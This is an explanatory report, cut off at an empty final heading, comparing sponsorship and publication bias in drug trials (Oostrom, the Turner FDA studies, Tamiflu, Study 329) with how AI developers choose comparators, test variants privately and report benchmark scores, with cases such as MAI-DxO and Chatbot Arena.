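More recent trials show a similar tendency. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 600 highly cited trials. Of the 303 funded only by companies, 92% reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of the 106 funded by both companies and others. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, since doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works. In 37% of the trials funded only by companies, company analysts did all the data analysis.

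### The same drugs under different sponsors

None of this proves that funding changes results, because companies may have better drugs to test or may drop the bad ones before a large trial. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors.

One pair was venlafaxine, which Wyeth sold as Effexor, and fluoxetine, which Eli Lilly sold as Prozac. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing them, and Effexor did better in 12. In three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in only one. Three trials are too few to be conclusive, so Oostrom combined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were randomized and double-blind. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed an author, or appeared in the authors'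 conflict-of-interest statements.

Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how the calculation works. In trials with a sponsor's involvement, an average of 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% of those on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of two points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two leads, or 14 points. Comparing leads instead of raw response rates matters because patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials.

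Across all the pairs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread) to a drug's lead over the placebo or the least effective drug in the trial. The average lead was 0.35, so a drug looked about 49% more effective when its maker was involved. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial, compared with an average chance of 39%. When Oostrom used only company-funded trials, in which each company has a reason to want the other's drug to do worse, the increase in apparent effectiveness was 83%. This fits what Bero and colleagues found for statins.

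The data rule out several explanations:

- **Better drugs or weaker rivals.** Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs, and do test them against worse competitors. But every comparison is between trials of the same two drugs, so neither habit can produce the 49%.
- **Timing.** Companies run more of their trials early in a drug's life, and a drug may have won approval partly through a run of lucky results. Allowing for the time since approval reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.14.
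- **Measured differences in design.** Sponsored and other trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and their patients were about equally ill at the start. Adjusting for these and other recorded features left an effect of 0.16.

Trial design may still explain part of the effect. Oostrom estimated that the recorded design features accounted for 4% of it, but the 95% interval runs from −38% to 45%. The data also left out some features, such as how closely staff monitored the patients. The main cause seems to be that companies tended not to publish trials in which their drugs did badly, and the effect shrank after medical journals began to require preregistration.

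These figures come from trials of psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants, so they don't justify discounting an AI developer's claim by 49%. In the antipsychotic trials alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

Oostrom's method deliberately excludes the effect of choosing which rival drug to test against, though that choice may be the easiest way to produce a flattering result. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, run the trial perfectly and report it honestly, but doctors still can't judge from the result whether the drug is better than the best alternative.

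The dose and the choice of patients can have the same effect, as a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort shows. In 1996 an unsponsored review concluded that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. A later trial by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, concluded that St John's wort did not work for major depression. The trial report criticized earlier studies for using "inadequate doses of the antidepressant". Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest supporters did not expect it to help such people. Both findings could be correct for the patients studied.

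Trials often measure the outcome that is quickest to collect. Of the 192 trials that Bero and colleagues examined, 189 measured only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, instead of events such as heart attacks and deaths. This was true whoever paid for the trial, so it is a weakness of the whole field and not just of sponsors. But it lets a company show that its drug is better on a measure that patients do not directly care about.

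The choice of which results to report also affects medical AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 general models on 29 standardised cases. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A developer could report only the final-diagnosis score, which would be impressive and accurate but of little use to a doctor who wanted help in the first few minutes with a patient.

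Finally, a company can describe an ordinary result as better than it is. The weaker agreement Cochrane found between results and conclusions is evidence of this. Noninferiority trials make it easy, because "not much worse" can become "as good as" in the summary and then a stronger claim in an advertisement.

The table matches each choice to an AI evaluation. All but one of the examples come from developers' claims described earlier.

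| Choice | Version in a drug trial | Version in an AI evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A weak competing drug | An old model or a rival's lesser product | LexisNexis advertised its lead over Ask Practical Law AI when results for Westlaw's stronger tool were available |
| Dose | Too little of the competing drug | Better prompts, tools or documents for the developer's own model | Thomson could search Westlaw while its rivals searched the open web |
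| Outcome | Cholesterol instead of heart attacks | A measure that leaves out common or serious errors | LexisNexis's promise covered only whether linked citations were real |
| Population | Patients the competing drug is unlikely to help | Questions that suit the developer's own product | A hypothetical tool for pharmacists that its maker tests only on drugs in its own library |
| Wording | Conclusions stronger than the results | A headline figure with an unclear meaning | Corti's "more than 25%" could mean a ratio or percentage points |

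All of these can have innocent explanations. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to a figure Oostrom quotes, so a company has good reason to start one only if it expects success. An AI developer likewise tends to release a model after its own tests show an improvement. A company also knows how to get the best from its product, and may test it against a weaker rival because most customers use that rival. But a buyer does not need to decide whether the company acted in good faith, since either way a lead over a weak rival will not predict a lead over a strong one.

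### Medical models and the models they came from

The fairest comparison for a model with extra medical training is usually the same model without it. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models and two that also read images. These were general models that their developers had trained further on public biomedical text.

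The wording of a prompt can change a model's score, so Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately. If a developer spends weeks improving the prompt for its own model and then gives the same prompt to a rival, the comparison is unfair to the rival. The researchers also counted a difference as a win only if it was statistically significant.

On medical questions, with three worked examples in each prompt, the medical language models beat their own base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered ten medical language models and added questions about clinical notes, which are closer to hospital work. On those questions the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. One possible reason is that the base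 models had already learned much of the public medical text, so training on it again added little and may have damaged other skills.

These models are now old, and the result does not show that specialised training never works. Thomson Reuters more recently measured a five-point gain on legal tasks over its Qwen base model, but it was testing its own product. It also gave every model the same prompts, which is a weaker safeguard than finding the best prompt for each, because one prompt may suit some models better than others. Still, when a developer publishes its base model's score, readers can see what its own training added, which they cannot learn from comparisons with other companies' models alone.

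### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors

Choosing human experts to compare a model against is harder than choosing another model, because someone has to decide which experts to recruit and what help they can have. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows how much these decisions matter. It is software that makes a general language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely conditions, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the panel's work.

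Microsoft first described the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else, including the medical history and test results. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for tests the real patient never had. When the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, another model grades it on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

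The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases and averaged 20% correct; the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got 80% right at a lower estimated cost than the doctors, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting, which was more expensive.

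The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues explained that the cases are available online, so a doctor could have found the answers with a search. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not an AI tool's. These reasons are sensible, and the paper lists the rule among its limitations. But doctors at work look things up, ask colleagues and refer puzzling patients to specialists. The researchers themselves wrote that expecting any single doctor to master the full range of these cases would be unrealistic.

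A smaller concern is that o3 was both the grader and the model inside MAI-DxO, and a model might give higher grades to answers written in its own style. Doctors at Microsoft checked 112 of the grades and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. This is reassuring, although the check was not independent.

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The comparison was fairer than before because it now included doctors who could use textbooks and web searches. These doctors got 36% of the journal cases right, compared with 22% for doctors without reference material and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The study also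 added cases from an American emergency department. The system got 80% of these right, and doctors got 47%.

Most coverage gave the general models far less attention than the doctors. Сизов (2026) notes in a Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 78.9% of the journal cases right on its own, with a short, simple prompt. MAI-DxO added about four points. It raised the newer GPT-5.5's accuracy on the journal cases from 72% to almost 87%, but GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without MAI-DxO.

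The last column below, calculated from these figures, states each result in the form that a developer might advertise.

| Compared with | Cases | Comparator's accuracy | MAI-DxO's accuracy | Fewer wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | Journal | 22% | 83% | 78% |
| Doctors with textbooks and web searches | Journal | 36% | 83% | 73% |
| Doctors | Emergency | 47% | 80% | 62% |
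| GPT-5 alone | Journal | 78.9% | About 83% | About 19% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Emergency | About 85% | About 85% | About none |

So most of the lead over doctors comes from the general model, not Microsoft's software. A hospital that already has access to GPT-5.5 would learn much more from the bottom row than from the top one. The software also cut the estimated cost of a journal case by about $3,000 when it ran on GPT-5. It helps weaker models more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%.

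Even the comparison with GPT-5 may overstate the software's advantage. Microsoft developed MAI-DxO with advice from doctors, while Nori and colleagues deliberately gave the general models a minimal prompt to show what they could do without special preparation. That was a reasonable aim, but GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 on the journal cases when each worked alone, which suggests that a short prompt may lower some models' scores. A test in the style of Jeong and colleagues would give the general model the best prompt that could be found, and then measure what the panel of simulated doctors adds.

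The study gives good evidence that a current AI system can outperform a generalist working alone, even one with a search engine, on rare and puzzling cases. It does not show that the system is better than the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases, because none took part. The journal cases also included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) points out that the research used simulations rather than real consultations.

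Microsoft has started to address some of this. It has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will receive their normal care and, if they agree, also use MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors'. The company also plans to give researchers its evaluation code, which would let outsiders change the prompts and comparators.

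### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Repeating a drug trial takes years and millions of dollars, while repeating a software test can take an afternoon. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model in MAI-DxO at about 15 cents a case, or less than $50 for all 304. An outsider with the code could check an AI claim far more easily than a drug claim. But the low cost also lets a developer that wants a good result try dozens of prompts, settings and sets of questions in private and publish the best one, which no drug company could afford to do with late-stage trials.

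A drug such as venlafaxine is also the same molecule in every trial, so Oostrom could combine trials that were decades apart. AI products change too quickly for that. Microsoft's first paper on MAI-DxO relied mainly on o3, and by the time *Science* published the study 16 months later, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A developer can often answer an unfavourable test by saying that the product has since improved, as LexisNexis and OpenAI did.

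These differences make it hard to guess whether sponsorship has a larger or smaller effect in AI. Tests are cheap to repeat and rivals can quickly rebut a claim, which could discourage developers from exaggerating. But all the trials in Oostrom's study were randomised and double-blind, and companies' drugs still did better in the trials they sponsored. An AI developer that writes the questions, chooses the comparator and grades the answers has more freedom to influence the result than those companies had.

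Measuring the effect directly would require several parties to test the same versions of the same two products. Scores for a single product can't establish a sponsorship effect, even when they differ as much as the error rates that NVIDIA and Corti published for Parakeet, NVIDIA's speech recognition model. If each company had tested the same versions of Parakeet and Corti's system on its own recordings, anyone could compare the gap between the two systems in one company's test with the gap in the other's, as Oostrom did for paroxetine and the placebo. Harder recordings would tend to raise both systems' error rates, so a large difference between the gaps would be much better evidence that the choice of tester had affected the result.

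## How much do unpublished results distort the record, and did registration help?

Journal articles once overstated the effectiveness of a group of antidepressants by about a third, compared with the complete set of trials. The gap was smaller for later drugs, after journals and the US government began requiring companies to list trials in a public registry. Registration probably explains some of the improvement, although other things changed at the same time. AI developers also test their products in private, and few outsiders learn how many tests they ran.

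### What the US drug regulator can see

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). It is hard to measure because outsiders usually can't count the unpublished studies.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can see drug trial results that journals never publish. A company that wants to sell a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results obtained by that method, along with the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore cannot quietly drop a failed trial or present a more flattering outcome as the main one. *Selective Publication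 of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

The researchers examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. When they could not find an article about a trial, they wrote to the company by certified mail to ask whether one existed.

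| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive when the FDA had not | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive.

Besides the 23 missing trials, 31% of the total, the 11 misleading articles distorted the record. In the trials behind these articles, the drug had not done significantly better than the placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. Each article highlighted a different, positive result as if it were the main one, and nine of the 11 omitted the original outcome.

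Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over the placebo in standard deviations. In the FDA's data, the average advantage was 0.31 for all the trials and 0.37 for the published ones. In the journal articles, it was 0.41. So roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 came from articles that reported better figures than the FDA had for the same trials. The drugs looked 32% more effective as a result, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

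The study could not establish whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that companies were at least partly responsible, because when a drug's maker had no stake in the trial, journals published poor results almost as often as good ones.

Even the FDA's files are incomplete. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, pointed out that they omit many trials run after approval, and that the study covered only drugs approved in the United States. The true effect may therefore be even smaller. The severity of the bias also varies by type of drug. For antipsychotics, Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, found articles on 20 of 24 trials and no statistically significant link between a trial's result and its publication.

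### Newer antidepressants

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. These drugs had 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 had articles that agreed with the FDA. Seven of the other 15 (47%) had articles that agreed, compared with about one in ten such trials for the older drugs.

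Six of the remaining eight trials never appeared in a journal. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out and so produced a statistically significant result. The article did not report that the individual trials had failed until the fifth page of its results.

The journals still exaggerated the drugs' average benefit over placebo, but by 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.10. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared. With only four drugs, though, one company's habits can change the result a lot. Five of the six unpublished trials were of the same drug, vilazodone.

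The paper's list of trials also gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, but six of the eight trials without a number never did. One would expect this pattern if public registration makes a trial harder to leave unpublished. It does not prove that registration made the difference, because the unregistered trials may have been older.

### The registration rules and how well they work

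The US government opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers who started a trial on or after 1 July 2005 had to register it before enrolling any patients, and those with older trials had until 13 September. The registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

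Journals cannot force anyone to reveal a result they don't want to publish, but a 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not an article appears. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and report outcomes within a year of its primary completion date, when they have the final data on the main outcome.

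Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law's reporting requirement. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) lists the exclusions, including the earliest drug trials, observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and feasibility studies of devices.

Compliance has also been poor. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of sponsors complied and the government had never fined a sponsor. In 2022 Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion and blamed a lack of political will. Officials have since put more pressure on sponsors. After a critical audit in August 2022, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, sent more than 300 letters about possible violations, and the FDA now publishes its own warnings. *Evaluating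 the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) lists the penalty as $14,724 per study per day, or more than $5 million a year.

A registry is useful even when sponsors fail to report results, because it shows how many trials have missing results. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials that sponsors had registered between 2006 and 2010 and that met the study's criteria, but had results for only 23% of them. Without the registry, an outsider would not have known that the other trials existed.

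### Did registration change the results?

The sponsorship effect Oostrom measured fell by a statistically significant amount after the journals' 2005 rule, but the difference between registered and unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level. The effect of registration is difficult to isolate because the law on reporting results arrived at about the same time and attitudes to secrecy were changing.

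*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall.

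Kaplan and Irvin suggested that registration had stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. However, researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. For example, standard treatments may have improved by then, which would leave less room for a new drug to improve outcomes.

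The timing is also a problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Their researchers may have registered them before publication, but probably not before the trials began. Very large trials also often fail anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 such trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome, though that is still well above 8%.

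In 12 of the same study's 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to pick their headline outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have looked like successes. This shows how much freedom researchers have when a study measures many things. The finding is less famous than the study's comparison of two periods, but it is better evidence because it does not depend on that comparison.

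### Outcomes that change after registration

Researchers can still register one main outcome and publish another. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) checked 389 trials with a clearly registered main outcome and found that 130 had changed at least one main outcome by publication. Most often, the researchers had left out the registered outcome or no longer labelled it as the main one.

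The trials that had changed an outcome reported effects that were 16% larger on average. That figure is uncertain, because it fell to 4% and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out trials with more than two treatment groups. Among the trials with enough data to calculate an effect, about 20% of those funded by companies had changed an outcome, compared with 37% of those with public funding.

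Leading journals have not prevented outcome switching. The COMPare project checked 67 trials in five top medical journals in 2015 and 2016. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure. COMPare could count these changes because the researchers had put their plans on record. Registration exposes switching only if someone compares the plan with the article.

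A stricter remedy is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and, before anyone knows the results, decides whether to publish the study. More than 300 journals offered this option by 2021, though Turner and colleagues noted that major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

### The best of ten AI variants

An AI developer can exaggerate a product's accuracy just by testing several versions and reporting the best score. Suppose a company has ten variants of a legal research tool, each of which would answer 80% of customers' questions correctly. It gives all ten the same 500-question test. Luck will move each score a little above or below 80%, and the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

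√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points.

If the variants' errors are independent, the best of ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 2.75 points, above the true value. The company can therefore expect to report 82.75%, which makes its error rate appear to be 17.25% instead of 20%. It could advertise "14% fewer errors" than an equally good rival that took the test only once.

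In practice, variants of one product tend to fail on many of the same questions, which reduces the gain from choosing among them. If *r* is the correlation between their scores, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, it falls from 2.75 points to about 1.9. If all ten variants fail on the same questions, their scores are identical and the gain is zero.

| Variants tested | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.5 |
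|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| 27 | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 83.2% |

The company can get these scores without lying or hiding a bad product, and it may sincerely believe it has found the best variant. A simple check is to retest the winner on 500 new questions, where its expected score is 80%.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so the one with the highest score may well be better than the others. Its score will still tend to be too high, because the company chose it for a result that was partly luck.

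### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The operators turn the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. The scores measure what people like, not how often a model errs, but choosing the best of several scores has the same effect on both measures.

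For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies were behind the anonymous models. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. A company could test many variants and have only the released model's score published. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

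To see how much a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. They then entered two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulations are less convincing. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. The gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

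The Llama 4 release also showed that the model with the published score may not be the one people can use. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It estimated that a developer who ran 50 tests, with 3,000 votes, would gain only about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also argued that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

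The operators are right that new votes correct the score, for the same reason that new questions would correct the legal tool's score. Their point about margins of error is weaker, because the two copies were equally good and a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Willison objected that the operators' first response had ignored the central complaint that companies could test dozens of models, choose which score to publish and keep the rest secret.

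Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with much of the bias in the published score. But Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

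When a company tests a legal or medical product on its own fixed set of questions, no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. The score stays inflated until someone tests the product on new questions.

### Could AI developers register their tests?

Singh and colleagues also proposed a publicly disclosed limit on private testing, such as three variants per developer at a time. With this limit and permanent publication of scores, a leaderboard would work somewhat like a trial registry, because every model a developer entered would leave a record.

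Some evaluations can already be registered in other ways. Researchers can file a dated plan with a general registry such as the Open Science Framework, and the Stanford and Yale team preregistered its test of legal research tools. A hospital testing an AI tool on patients can register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, and US law may require it to if the tool is a regulated medical device. But that law covers clinical trials, so it does not apply when a developer tests its model on exam questions.

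Preregistration is also easier to fake for a software test than for a drug trial, because a company can't secretly run a trial with hundreds of patients and then pretend to start it. An AI developer could run a test, register a plan that suits the results, and repeat the test, all within days. A developer's plan is therefore much stronger evidence if an outsider withholds the test questions until the developer has filed it.

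Turner and colleagues could measure what was missing because a company must submit its trials to the FDA to get approval to sell a drug. A company can sell a legal research tool without showing its tests to any regulator, so there is no official file to compare with its advertising. When Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found Westlaw's AI tool about 90% accurate, outsiders could not tell whether other tests had given lower figures.

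A complete file would also be hard to define. Developers test unfinished models repeatedly to find faults, and most of those results are of little use in judging the final product. The FDA's rule is a more practical template because it covers the trials a company intends to use in its application, not every laboratory experiment. An AI developer could similarly register each test it might use to support a public claim, and later disclose every score and the number of variants and prompts it tried.

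The developer would also have to name its main measure in advance. Otherwise it could disclose every test and still emphasize whichever measure came out well, as the 11 misleading antidepressant articles did.

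## What do reanalysis and replication by third parties add?

When outsiders repeat a published calculation, in medicine or in AI, they usually get about the same answer. The famous reversals in medicine came from researchers who obtained records that the original articles had summarised or left out. A score confirmed by an outsider is therefore good evidence that the developer measured what it says it measured, but it is not good evidence that customers will see as few errors.

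### Three kinds of check

An outsider could check the claim of "40% fewer errors" made for the hypothetical drug-dosing tool in three ways. Rerunning the company's test with the same questions and marking would catch a miscount, or a score that came from a different version of the product. Reanalysing the saved answers using other rules could mean counting refusals as errors, which would eliminate the tool's lead. Replicating the study with new questions might show that the original ones happened to suit the tool.

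| Check | What stays the same | Faults it can find | Faults it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Data and analysis | Arithmetic mistakes, software bugs, results that don't follow from the stated method | A badly chosen measure or comparator |
| Reanalysis | Data | Misclassified events, outcomes picked after the fact, conclusions that rest on one debatable choice | Luck in which patients or questions the study included |
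| Replication | The claim under test | Lucky results, and results that hold only for the original patients or questions | A weakness that both studies share, such as ignoring severity |

In medicine, a rerun starts from the data the original researchers collected, but an outsider rerunning a test of an AI model usually puts the questions to the model again, and its answers may change. This makes the rerun a slightly stricter test, because it can also expose a score that came from one lucky run.

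### The Tamiflu dispute

Many governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, for use in an influenza pandemic. An early Cochrane review of the drug relied on an analysis of ten company-sponsored trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. When the reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the underlying data to update their work, the company at first declined and then sent a selection of files. The reviewers warned that their 2006 findings on complications might be unreliable.

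They then stopped relying on journal articles and turned to clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies write for regulators. Roche supplied about 3,200 pages. A freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, brought tens of thousands more in 2011. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* lists what the reviewers learned from these documents, including how many trials existed and that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published papers did not report any. The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on more than 160,000 pages about 46 trials of anti-influenza drugs.

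The argument continued despite the documents, and *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes both sides. The Cochrane team averaged over every patient in the trials, whether or not they turned out to have influenza, and found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than 24 hours. A later analysis, funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche, also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Those patients recovered about a day sooner with Tamiflu, while patients with other illnesses did not benefit.

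Both results can be right. Suppose the drug shortens influenza by 25 hours and does nothing for other illnesses. If two-thirds of patients with flu-like symptoms have influenza, the average benefit for the whole group is about 17 hours. A doctor who prescribes the drug without testing should care about that average, while one who tests first should care about the benefit in confirmed cases. More data could not settle which group to count. Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers had a similar disagreement over whether to judge Ask Practical Law AI on questions it was not designed to answer.

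Newer trials helped answer a separate question, whether Tamiflu (oseltamivir) keeps people out of hospital. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, combined the study reports with published trials, including some that no company had run. It did not detect a benefit. The patients were in their mid-40s on average and few went to hospital, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit. Even then, doctors would have to treat a very large number of similar patients to prevent one admission.

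### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1998, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression in a trial known as Study 329. The 2001 article on the trial presented the drug as safe and effective. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

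Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same trial. GSK approved their analysis plan in December 2013 and let them work on the data through a remote online system. The 275 patients had taken paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance. Neither drug did significantly better than the placebo on any measure of effectiveness in the trial's original plan.

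The safety finding required older and messier records. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the researchers obtained the original case report forms, on which trial staff had recorded what happened to each patient, for 34% of the participants. They decided that the company had put some events in the wrong category, such as "mood lability" instead of the more serious "suicidality". After reclassifying these events, they reported a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine. Someone who reran the analysis on the company's coded data would have kept the company's categories and confirmed the original result.

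Deciding whether an event was suicidal takes judgment, and the researchers had competing interests. One of them, David Healy, had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. A law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse company documents for a class action over this same trial. They disclosed both facts and published their detailed data tables and code, so anyone who suspects them of exaggerating can check the evidence. An AI company's critic or competitor can also do useful checking if they disclose their interests and publish their data and code.

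The journal took ten years to respond formally. Retraction Watch reported in *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) that other papers had cited the 2001 article 451 times, some approvingly. The journal attached an expression of concern shortly after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued to force a retraction. A judge later dismissed the suit, Retraction Watch reported in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

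### When outsiders get the same result

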